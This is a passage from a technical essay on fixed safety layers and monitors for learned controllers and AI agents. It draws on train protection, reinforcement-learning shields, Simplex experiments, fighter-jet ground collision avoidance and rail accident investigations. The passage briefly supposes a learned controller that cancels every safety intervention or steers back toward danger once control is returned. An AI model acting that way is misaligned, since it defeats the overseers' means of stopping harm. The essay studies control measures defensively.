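Fixed rules can still be useful here if they cover only the few actions that nobody can undo and leave the rest to backups and ordinary supervision. Such rules do not have to define what a well-tidied drive is.

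A monitor can often enforce rules of this sort exactly. Ray's examples are a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. The monitor needs only a running total for the first and a single bit for the second, and no information about why the agent is attempting the transfer. *VIGIL* (2026), another monitor for agents, enforces similar rules, such as allowing an action only after a particular check.

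Keeping the rules simple also makes them easier to check. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no procedure can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. A computer can determine this if counters can only go up, which is enough for spending limits, and the rules meet a few other restrictions.

The company can also change the task so that fewer acts are irreversible. If it keeps every old version of every file for 90 days, the agent can delete or overwrite a file without destroying it. Last night's backup is then a safe state to return to, roughly like a stopped train. Railways also had to create their favourable conditions, by fencing the line, dividing the track into circuits and installing interlockings.

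Limits on quantity help with harms that nobody has listed. If the agent may change at most 500 files a day and nobody notices a mistake for three days, it can damage at most 1,500 files, less than 1% of the drive. The limit caps the number of damaged files but not the harm, since one of them may be the price list.

Pérez-Acle offers another reason not to give up on such rules. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can allow or refuse the programs in between, so it does not have to classify every program correctly. For the shared drive, the company could start by listing what the job requires, which is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong. The job may require little more than creating folders and moving files between places with the same readers.

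Backups cannot undo a leak of company information. If the agent can tidy the files without sending email, the company should remove the agent's email access altogether, because a monitor that allowed some messages would have to judge what they reveal.

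## Experiments with learned controllers behind fixed limits

If its assumptions hold, a protection layer provably works with any controller. Experiments with particular controllers are still useful because the proofs don't establish how well a learned controller does its job behind a fixed limit, how the limit affects what the controller learns, or whether the layer's model is close enough to a real machine.

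### Learning behind a shield

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks. In the simplest, a robot on a small grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. On a larger grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only robots without a shield earned negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

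The robot learned quickly partly because it could submit a ranked list of three actions to the shield, which carried out the first safe one. The robot also learned from the rejected actions, so it could learn about up to four actions in a single step. On the larger grid, only a robot that submitted such lists and received no penalty for rejected actions found the best path.

The other tasks gave similar results. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. Both water tank controllers learned the best way to run the valve, but the shielded one learned it sooner.

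The lack of violations is unsurprising, at least on the grids, where the shield's model matched the simulation exactly. The faster learning is more informative, but the paper shows it with reward curves and doesn't give the number of runs behind each. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) describe trying to reproduce studies of safe learning, which they don't name, with the original code. In some, only the unprotected agents faced the harder starting positions, or only the safe method had been tuned. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

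In the more recent tests in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. A good reward therefore does not show that a controller is safe, so experimenters have to count violations separately.

### Does the controller come to depend on the layer?

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out whether a layer that corrects a controller during training keeps it from learning to act safely on its own. The agents had to keep a pendulum upright or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For each setup, the team trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each finished agent 100 times, both with the layer and without it.

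The docking layer enforces something like a braking curve. The spacecraft may approach at up to 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, which allows 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. A docking succeeds only if the spacecraft moves at 0.2 m/s or less within 20 metres, so obeying the layer does not guarantee success.

The table gives results for one learning algorithm and one type of Simplex layer. In half of the setups, the agent lost some reward each time the layer intervened.

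| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to depend on the layer. Even within one setup, some of the ten agents did and others did not, so training a single agent could easily mislead a developer.

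Success rates can also hide the problem. 2D docking agents trained with another type of Simplex layer, but without a penalty for its interventions, succeeded 85% of the time with the layer on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke the speed limits on an average of 155 steps out of 230. Agents penalised for interventions broke them on about 1 step in a 703-step attempt. Agents trained with neither a layer nor a penalty broke them on about half of their steps, so in this case the missing penalty seems to have mattered more than the presence of the layer.

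Hamilton and colleagues found that the most effective method was to train without a safety layer and penalise violations. That is fine in a simulator, but where accidents during training are unacceptable, they recommend keeping the layer and adding a penalty each time it intervenes.

A later experiment found much stronger dependence on the safety layer. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a control barrier function corrected their commands. Robots trained with a standard learning algorithm all reached their goals with this layer in place, but when the team removed it, 98.3% of 300 test episodes had a collision.

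To see why this happens, suppose a learned train driver reaches the braking curve and requests full power, but the layer brakes instead. The train slows just as it would have if the driver had requested the brakes, and the driver gets the same reward. Nothing in the driver's experience favours braking, and the learning algorithm may even overvalue the request for power. The layer also keeps the train out of dangerous situations, so the driver gets no practice in them.

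Gadipudi and colleagues dealt with these two causes separately. They first used an algorithm that learns only from the commands the robots actually carried out, which cut collisions from 98.3% to 8%. They then generated near-collision situations, calculated what the layer would do in each, and trained the robots to imitate it. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes across six settings. Robots that received a description of the whole scene still collided in 7 to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The team also flew small quadrotors without the layer, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

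Hamilton and colleagues had also trained agents on the executed commands, but those agents performed very poorly. In one set of docking tests, none of them ever succeeded. The two teams' results probably differ because Hamilton's learning algorithm was designed to learn from its own choices, while the later team's was designed to learn from any recorded action.

The 1,800 episodes were split into 300 per setting, which is only enough to be 95% confident that the collision rate in each is below about 1%. With 16 robots instead of the three used in training, the collision rate rose to 7%. The training made the robots depend far less on the layer, but a railway would still need one.

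Gadipudi and colleagues had a practical reason for removing the layer, which has to consider every pair of robots together. With 20 robots, this took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. ATC-NS doesn't have this problem because each train calculates its own limit.

Training a controller with the safety layer can improve performance if the layer stays in place afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent behind an ideal layer, which prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible, eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. *FAITH* (2026) reports that rewards fell when the controller had not trained with the layer it would later use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same layer during and after training so that the controller learns to avoid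 needless overrides. The last two studies used learned layers, so they provide only indirect evidence about fixed ones.

Dependence on the layer then removes the second line of defence. With the invented figures used earlier for a driver and a train stop, a controller that leaves nearly every red signal to the equipment raises the combined risk from one in 10 million to almost one in 1,000. The proof still holds while the layer works, but the controller no longer helps if the layer fails. Developers can measure this dependence by switching the layer off in a simulator, as Hamilton and colleagues did.

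### Needless stops

A layer that stops too often may be safe but not worth using. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested two layers with a learned driving system in the CARLA car simulator. Both layers use a conventional program to detect obstacles from laser measurements. The program is certain to detect an obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, so a speed can be calculated from which the car can always stop in time.

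To make the learned system overlook an obstacle, the team recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran the car ten times in each of two situations with each layer, and did the same with no layer.

| | Unprotected | Older layer | New layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
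| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The older layer brakes for any obstacle it classifies as too close, even one in the next lane. The new layer uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are, and releases the throttle instead of braking if the obstacle is in the next lane. Completed runs with the new layer still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected car.

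The improvement comes from letting a learned component influence the protection layer, which designers normally avoid. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new danger as long as lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, since a car with wrong lane estimates is unsafe anyway. They count two functions as independent if neither uses the other's output. But in their tests, one neural network performed both functions using the same sensor data, so bad weather or an unusual scene could affect both at once.

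The researchers also calculate the chance of a crash when both detectors fail. In an example with invented figures, a lane error causes a crash 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the new layer half the time. If both detectors fail, the chance of a crash is then 92% for the unprotected car, 20% with the older layer and 56% with the new one. Whether the extra journeys completed with the new layer justify its higher risk compared with the older one depends on how often both detectors fail together, which the experiment did not measure. The researchers also assumed that sensors never fail and obstacles never move.

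Another of their ideas, which seems less risky, is for the layer to send the obstacle's position to the planning software so that it can propose another route before the brakes come on. The layer checks the new route as strictly as the first. In a different simulator, whose planner could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

An agent may take longer with the layer because it has to obey the limits. In one set of docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues, agents trained without a penalty took an average of 349 steps with the layer and 230 without it, but the faster runs repeatedly broke the speed limits.

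Another problem is rapid switching. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes controllers that oscillate because they keep triggering the layer. A layer can also intervene so often that the system's success is little evidence of how well the controller performs on its own. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a pendulum controller could issue commands only at a fixed interval, and the layer intervened on 80.6% of steps.

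### Safe driving, failed missions

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes tests of a simulated car that had to pass checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish before its fuel ran out. The researchers introduced faults into its high-level commands that could make it skip a checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel. They ran each method 108 times.

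The car completed 44% of its missions both without protection and with a Simplex layer that monitored only driving safety. That layer checked for collisions and for leaving the road, but a car can skip a checkpoint without coming near another vehicle. The success rate rose to 73% with a check that also covered the mission.

The commands in these runs came from a rule-based planner. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the success rate over 36 runs was 28% without protection, 25% with the driving-safety layer and 75% with the mission check. The difference between the first two rates could easily be due to chance.

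The mission check works much like a safe set. It predicts the next few steps and rejects any command that would leave the car unable to complete the mission. The success rate was 52% when the check predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, and predicting further ahead barely improved it. The check needs a precise statement of the mission, as a list of checkpoints, forbidden areas and a fuel limit.

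Recognising a bad command was also not enough. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri examined, the backup had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also did not stay safe. The backup only slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which is not reliably safe in dense traffic. Full braking is a much stronger backup for a train.

On missions without faults, the check wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rates show no steady trend, and the mission success rates reported with them change in steps of about a sixth, which suggests only a handful of runs. The results show that false interventions happen but do not reliably measure how often.

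### From simulation to a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested the same protection layer in three increasingly realistic settings. A wheeled robot had to stay within one metre of a path. If the main controller endangered this, one of two verified backup controllers took over. The team reversed the main controller's steering to trigger these takeovers.

In the first setting, the simulated robot moved exactly as the layer's equations predicted. The team made 1,000 runs with each of four setups. Checking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within a metre of the path in every run. The second setting was a detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the third was the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in each.

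| How far ahead the layer looked | Idealised simulation | Detailed simulation, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the paths and numbers of runs differ. Still, the layer kept the robot within a metre in all 4,000 idealised runs but let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. The idealised simulation used the same equations as the layer, so it could confirm that the switching logic was right, but even many more runs could not have revealed that the equations left out wheel slip.

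The detailed simulation was much better but still too optimistic. Looking half a second ahead appeared to be enough in simulation, but the real robot then broke the one-metre limit in three interventions when it could use both backups. The team found by trial how far ahead the layer had to look, so the real robot's safety depended on a tested margin as well as the proof. Looking further ahead also makes the layer intervene earlier, which gives the main controller less freedom.

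The team put a learned controller in charge only after these tests. It was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. Looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the layer kept the robot within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs on an urban test track. Apart from interventions caused by breaks in the path data at the start and end of the track, it intervened three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds. This is encouraging, but we can learn little about rare failures from three runs, and without runs in which the layer was off, we cannot tell how much it contributed.

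The real robot also revealed a false intervention that the idealised simulation could not have predicted. When the navigation software replanned the path, the estimated curvature jumped and the backup took over for a single control step. Smoothing the estimate over a longer stretch of path can avoid this, but the layer may then miss a real sharp bend. Rapid switching was less of a problem. The team varied how far the robot had to recover before the main controller regained control, and found no systematic effect on how well the robot kept to the path.

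### Trains and aircraft

A learned driver on a line with automatic train protection would test the railway method more directly. Researchers have worked on parts of this. *Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies reinforcement learning to subway driving. Its controller can choose any acceleration within a range instead of a few fixed settings, and it accounts for how each choice affects the rest of the journey. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023) deals with safe learning for urban trains and cites earlier work that used a shield to plan how a single train should run.

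Testing a learned driver's timekeeping and energy use is fairly easy in a simulator. It is harder to test whether its driving makes the assumptions behind the braking curve less reliable, for instance by making the wheels slide more often. A simulator will show the effect on the train's measured position only if it models sliding correctly. The robot experiment suggests testing this on real rails, including wet ones.

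From December 2022, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In 2023, they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A can disconnect experimental software automatically if it exceeds set limits, and safety pilots on board can also switch it off. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported in April 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the controllers, but it also means the dogfights did not test the pilots' off switch.

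## Operating records of trains, aircraft and cars

Trains have run under automatic protection in daily service for more than 60 years, and some fighter aircraft have had a comparable system since 2014. Their records cover far more operation than any experiment with a learned controller. However, it is difficult to determine how much of a good record is due to the protection layer.

### The Tokaido Shinkansen

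No passenger has died in a derailment or collision on the Tokaido Shinkansen since it opened on 1 October 1964. JR Central's *About the Shinkansen*, the operator's own summary, reports about 7.0 billion passengers since then. In financial year 2023, the line ran 372 trains and carried 432,000 passengers a day, with an average delay of 1.6 minutes.

Passengers have died on the Shinkansen since 1964. A passenger caught in a train door at Mishima died in 1995, and others have since died in a fire that another passenger started and in a stabbing. ATC was never meant to prevent such deaths, but they contradict the statement by MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, that there have been no passenger fatalities since 1964. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Texas Central Railroad High-Speed Rail Safety Standards* (2020) uses more careful wording, referring to deaths and injuries from train accidents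 "such as a derailment or collision".

Passengers on the same train share any accident, so the seven billion passengers carried can't be counted as independent tests. Sixty-two years without a fatal derailment or collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of such accidents is below about one in 21 years. ATC-NS has run for less than 21 of those 62 years, so its own record shows only that the rate is below about one in seven years. There were also no such deaths in the previous 41 years, under the cruder stepped system, so the record can't show that ATC-NS is safer than the system it replaced.

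It is also hard to separate ATC's contribution from that of the rest of the railway, since each part deals with different dangers.

| Danger | Main protection on the Tokaido line |
|---|---|
| Running into the train ahead | ATC |
| Taking a bend or points too fast | ATC |
| Conflicting routes at a junction | Interlocking, with ATC to stop the trains |
| Hitting a road vehicle at a crossing | No level crossings |
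| Catching up with slow freight trains | A line used only by high-speed trains |
| A broken rail or axle | Inspection and maintenance |

ATC is probably much of the reason the trains have not collided with each other, because they run minutes apart and their drivers cannot see far enough to stop in time. It played no part in preventing collisions with lorries. Nobody can calculate what percentage of the safety record is due to ATC, because no comparable high-speed line has run for decades without train protection.

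Accounts of the line differ on how much ATC contributes to its safety. *Safety and Convenience* calls ATC the most important of the safety systems, while MLIT credits the carriages, control devices and operating management together. A company that planned a copy of the line to run between Dallas and Houston proposed to reproduce the trains, track, signalling, and Japanese operating and maintenance practices. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote its safety rules for that combination, on dedicated track without level crossings. JR Central's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) puts the company's total safety investment since its foundation at 4.8 trillion yen, and much of the equipment that money bought plays no part in calculating speed limits.

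### Adding protection to an existing railway

British estimates for TPWS come much closer to isolating the effect of train protection than the Shinkansen record does, because engineers added TPWS to a railway that was already running. They had finished the main installation by the end of 2003, and the junctions, lineside signals and most of the track stayed the same. By the British estimates, TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from signals passed at danger, or 60% of a broader risk.

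Both figures are estimates of risk rather than counts of deaths. Fatal collisions after a driver passed a red signal were already too rare for a few years of accident statistics to give a precise answer. Other things changed at about the same time, including the replacement of old carriages that crumpled badly in collisions. An estimate has to separate the chance of a collision from the harm it does, or it will include lives saved by stronger carriages in the benefit of TPWS.

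Drivers still pass nearly 300 signals at danger a year. That count mostly reflects how well people drive, while the risk estimate also reflects whether their trains stop before they reach a hazard. An operator that counted only a learned controller's mistakes could miss most of the benefit of a protection layer. Operators need to record how often the controller errs and how close each error comes to causing an accident.

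In 2008, the US Congress required many railways to install positive train control (PTC). The system can stop a train before certain collisions, or before it derails from excessive speed, enters a work zone without permission, or runs through points set the wrong way. By the end of 2020, PTC was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where the law required it. Most of this network carries freight, and much of it has level crossings, so PTC works without many of the Shinkansen's advantages.

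The US National Transportation Safety Board has listed more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented. More than 300 people died in them. These figures estimate what PTC might have achieved if the equipment had worked each time, and don't measure what it has achieved since.

The list still suggests how quickly a before-and-after comparison could produce an answer. It averages about three accidents a year. At that rate, a year without any would happen by chance only 5% of the time, so a large effect should show up quickly. A very high success rate takes much longer to establish. If PTC prevented only 90% of these accidents, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none in five years. The calculation also needs a baseline from the years just before PTC, because railways were improving in other ways too.

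Total railway deaths are not useful for this comparison because most people killed on American railways are trespassers or road users at level crossings, whom PTC generally cannot protect. PTC also does not prevent every collision when one train follows another at low speed and the driver must be able to stop within the distance they can see.

### A computed driver under ATC

Central Japan Railway plans to start using its automatic driving system on the Tokaido Shinkansen around 2028, with ATC still enforcing the speed limit. According to Railway Gazette, the driver will stay in the cab to deal with emergencies and will take over operating the doors from the conductor.

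Most automatic railways in Japan follow a speed curve prepared in advance and make up small differences in the timetable by adjusting station stops. Takami and Suzuki explain that this would not work well on the Tokaido line, where stations are far apart and trains follow many different stopping patterns. Their system checks for timing errors every 0.1 seconds and recalculates the speed curve during the journey whenever the error is too large. It follows the curve by choosing a power or brake setting based on the train's speed and position and the gradients and tunnels ahead.

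The company began testing the system at night in November 2021. In May 2023 a test train passed Kakegawa on time and reached Shizuoka two seconds early, stopping nine millimetres short of the mark. The company has since added daytime tests in the gaps between passenger trains, and Takami and Suzuki report that the timekeeping and stopping accuracy are highly repeatable.

The automatic driver computes its actions using a procedure that people wrote, rather than one produced by training. Engineers used a large amount of data from passenger trains to find out how much the brakes vary at low speed, where mechanical brakes bring each train to a stop. They then used the data to decide when the brakes should come on within that procedure.

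The tests therefore show that ATC does not need a human controlling the train's speed, and that a machine can drive well within ATC's limits. They provide little evidence of how ATC would cope with a controller that makes strange choices, because the one tested plans its speed to avoid being overridden. The driver also keeps the most open-ended part of the job, such as deciding what to do if a passenger falls ill or the train has to be evacuated.

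### Pulling an aircraft away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness, become disoriented or stop paying attention to their height. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover, and compares this with a stored terrain map. On the F-16, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear.

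Like a braking curve, this rule finds the last moment at which a fixed manoeuvre still works. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *θ*, then pulls up at *n* times the acceleration of gravity *g* without changing speed, the height it loses before levelling out is

(*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *θ*)/(*n* − 1)]

In a similar real case in March 2021, the system took control of an F-22 that was diving towards the Pacific at 42 degrees and about 800 mph, 1,378 metres above the water. Without a recovery, the aircraft would have hit the water in less than six seconds. For a 5 g pull, the formula gives an altitude loss of about 810 metres. The aircraft lost about 850 metres, according to figures in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g, and its version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map.

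FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from an effort to build open-source versions of the system, ranks preventing a collision third among the design priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The F-16 system uses the same order. Pilots will switch the system off if it acts too often, so it has to avoid interfering with them even during low flying and attacks on ground targets.

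Auto GCAS switches itself off when readings from the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation are doubtful, whereas JR East's digital ATC applies the emergency brake if it loses the train's position. Both choices make sense, because a needless stop on a railway seldom hurts anyone, but an automatic pull-up based on a wrong orientation reading could fly an upside-down aircraft into the ground.

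The pilot can also cancel an Auto GCAS recovery at any time. This is reasonable for a trained person who may have information the system lacks, but a learned controller with the same power could cancel every intervention. The system also depends on the pilot becoming able to fly again. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the average blackout from high acceleration as 12 seconds, with another 15 seconds for the pilot to recover, so Auto GCAS needs to keep the aircraft safe for about half a minute before handing it back. A learned controller with a lasting error might fly straight back towards the ground once it regained control.

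### Counting aircraft and pilots saved

By the latest count, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gave this figure at a conference covered in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figure may be out of date, because the US Air Force was already counting 12 saved F-16s in 2022, according to The Aviationist.

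The Air Force also counted three F-22s as saved, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one of them. In one of the disputed cases, the alarm sounded and the pilot recovered without the system taking control. The Air Force Safety Center called it a save because, without the alarm, the disoriented pilot would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water. The total is 15 aircraft if all three F-22s are included and 13 if only one is.

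Despite these disputes, the Auto GCAS record is some of the clearest evidence for a fixed override, because investigators can use the flight data from each incident to estimate where the aircraft would have gone without the override. The system also targets a type of accident that used to be common. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project reports no such accident involving the F-16 in more than eight years with the system.

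The US Navy is now following with a version for older F/A-18s that gives visual and audible warnings first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025. The aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted, and the team found only minor anomalies. They used 16 of the flights specifically to look for false interventions. Such flights can reveal design mistakes, but even if none of the 16 had a false intervention, the true rate could still be about one in six flights. The Navy planned to start introducing the system in 2026, and *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that newer aircraft will also get Auto GCAS.

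The idea has been harder to apply to small civilian aircraft, which climb too slowly to rely on one manoeuvre. The system therefore also considers climbing turns to the left and right. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested such a system in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. They then ran its logic on position data from more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially near airports.

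A normal landing is a deliberate descent to the ground, so the system suppresses its interventions near runways. Training flights that touch down and take off again could still trigger it, as could practice for emergency landings. Some false interventions came from errors in the recorded altitude rather than from the system itself.

A false intervention rate of 30% would be intolerable even if the system prevented every crash. If one flight in 100,000 would otherwise hit the ground (an invented figure), the system would intervene needlessly on about 30,000 flights for each one it saved. The fighter version can wait until the last moment because a fighter climbs so well. A controller with a weaker escape manoeuvre has to leave more room, so the protection layer classifies more of the controller's normal behaviour as dangerous.

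### Separate checks in cars

Ordinary cars also show the difference between a warning and an override. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared American cars with and without collision protection. Cars with warnings alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than unprotected cars, and those with both warnings and automatic braking did so 50% less often. People who choose to buy safety equipment may drive more carefully, so the true effects could differ somewhat.

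Automatic driving requires a more complete set of rules. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, published one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). A car following another must keep a distance of at least

*v*Δ + *A*Δ²/2 + (*v* + *A*Δ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the following car's speed, Δ its response time, *A* its maximum possible acceleration during that time and *b* the deceleration it will then apply. The first three terms are the same as for a train that a computer checks at intervals. The last term is the stopping distance of the car ahead, which is travelling at speed *w* and can brake no harder than *B*.

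Train protection leaves out the last term and treats the train ahead as if it were standing still. On a road this would waste a lot of space. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, with a response time of half a second and values of 3, 4 and 8 m/s² for *A*, *b* and *B*, the required distance is 73 metres with the last term and 121 metres without it. But the shorter distance is safe only if the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it can brake at 10 m/s², the following car needs 83 metres.

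People wrote these rules, so the check is not learned. But the positions and speeds it uses come from cameras and other sensors, and cars normally rely on neural networks to interpret at least some of that data. The car cannot use the formula to keep a safe distance from a motorcycle it has not detected.

Nvidia uses an arrangement more like Simplex in the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In January 2026, the company described a learned model that handles the core driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. Conventional driving software makes more of its decisions by written rules, so such a backup depends much less on learning than the main controller does. But conventional software usually still needs neural networks to recognise objects, so the backup is not a fixed layer in the same sense as ATC-NS.

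Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described more than one kind of check. Its safety report describes independent collision avoidance systems that monitor the road immediately ahead of and behind the car and can slow or stop it if the main system misses an object. In a December 2025 account of its newer software, the company said that the large learned model also produces signals for validating the car's planned path, so at least part of that check depends on learning.

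Waymo calculates that its cars had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles to September 2025. This is strong evidence about the combined effect of the sensors, the learned driver, the checks and Waymo's choice of where to operate. To estimate how much the checks contribute, Waymo would have to count how often they overrode the main system and work out what would have happened otherwise, as investigators do for F-16s.

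## Accidents that protection systems caused or failed to prevent

Accident investigators work back from one failure to its cause, often a single component or rule. The proof that a train will stop in time depends on a few assumptions, and in most of the accidents below, either one of these assumptions was false or the proof did not cover the danger.

| Accident | What people or equipment relied on | What happened |
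|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten, 2009; Wenzhou, 2011 | Track circuits detect every train | A section read clear with a train in it |
| Torikai, 1973; Talerddig, 2024 | The brakes reach the assumed deceleration | The wheels slid |
| Amagasaki, 2005 | The driver slows down for the bend | The driver did not, and no equipment checked |
| Urda, 2026 | The protection is working | It had failed, and a train ran on without it |
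| Adamuz, 2026 | The rails are intact | A rail had probably been broken for 22 hours |
| Hokuriku Tunnel, 1972 | A stopped train is safe | The train was on fire in a tunnel |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The sensor is right, or the pilots can correct the error | The sensor was wrong, and the pilots could not |

### A train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. Track circuits located the trains, and equipment beside the line sent each one a permitted speed.

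NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter amplifier of a faulty track circuit. The oscillation leaked to the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails, so a train's axles could not short it out. It resembled the real signal closely enough for the receiver to accept it. Five days before the accident, technicians had installed a part from another manufacturer and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the circuit working, which made the leak strong enough to affect the receiver.

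Track circuits are fail-safe against faults that cut off the signal, such as a broken wire, but this fault added a signal.

For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train, without a collision. A train it missed received no speed command, which the onboard equipment treated as an order to stop, but the train usually had enough momentum to reach the next circuit, where the system detected it again. On 22 June, a driver who preferred to drive manually entered the section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. His train stopped entirely inside the faulty circuit. The train behind had also stopped, but after 39 seconds its permitted speed rose from zero to 55 mph, and it accelerated round a bend that hid the train ahead. It hit that train less than a minute later, with its emergency brake on.

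Stopping a train when it loses commands is a sensible rule, but here it left a train standing where nothing protected it. The fault had also been harmless until someone drove differently. The NTSB points out that congestion could have slowed an automatically driven train in the same way, so manual driving was not the cause. Still, the case weakens the argument that a railway can change the controller without re-examining the protection. A retrained controller that approaches stations more slowly could expose a fault that had been harmless for years under its predecessor.

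The control centre received alarms about the circuit, but these cleared automatically, and the metro's track circuits generated about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. The equipment that set the speeds used only the present state of each circuit, so it could not identify when a train between two stations was no longer being detected.

Two pairs of the metro's trains had nearly collided near Rosslyn station in 2005 after a similar loss of detection. Engineers then wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed was familiar with it.

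After the accident, engineers found the oscillation in 208 transmitters. In 82 circuits it had also reached the receiver, and eight of those needed correction. The NTSB recommended removing all modules of this type, testing track circuits regularly, and adding an alarm for when a train disappears from detection. The alarm seems especially valuable because it relies only on the fact that a real train cannot disappear, so it can reveal faults nobody anticipated.

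### Old data at Wenzhou

On 23 July 2011, a Chinese high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou. The accident killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Yang and Cao (2012). A fuse had failed during a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, and a signal wrongly showed green. Railway Gazette reports that a technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed the fourth, the green one. A signal stuck at green is harder to notice than one stuck at red because it appears to be working.

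The Chinese government's investigators found that the trackside equipment stopped receiving new readings after the fuse blew and kept using the last one, which showed the section as clear. A train then entered the section and stopped there, and the equipment let the next train enter behind it.

Digital ATC can safely use an old message for several seconds because the train ahead normally only moves away. But a reading that a section is empty becomes false as soon as a train enters, so equipment has to treat the section as occupied when that reading is missing. Designers have to decide how to handle missing data separately for each kind of data.

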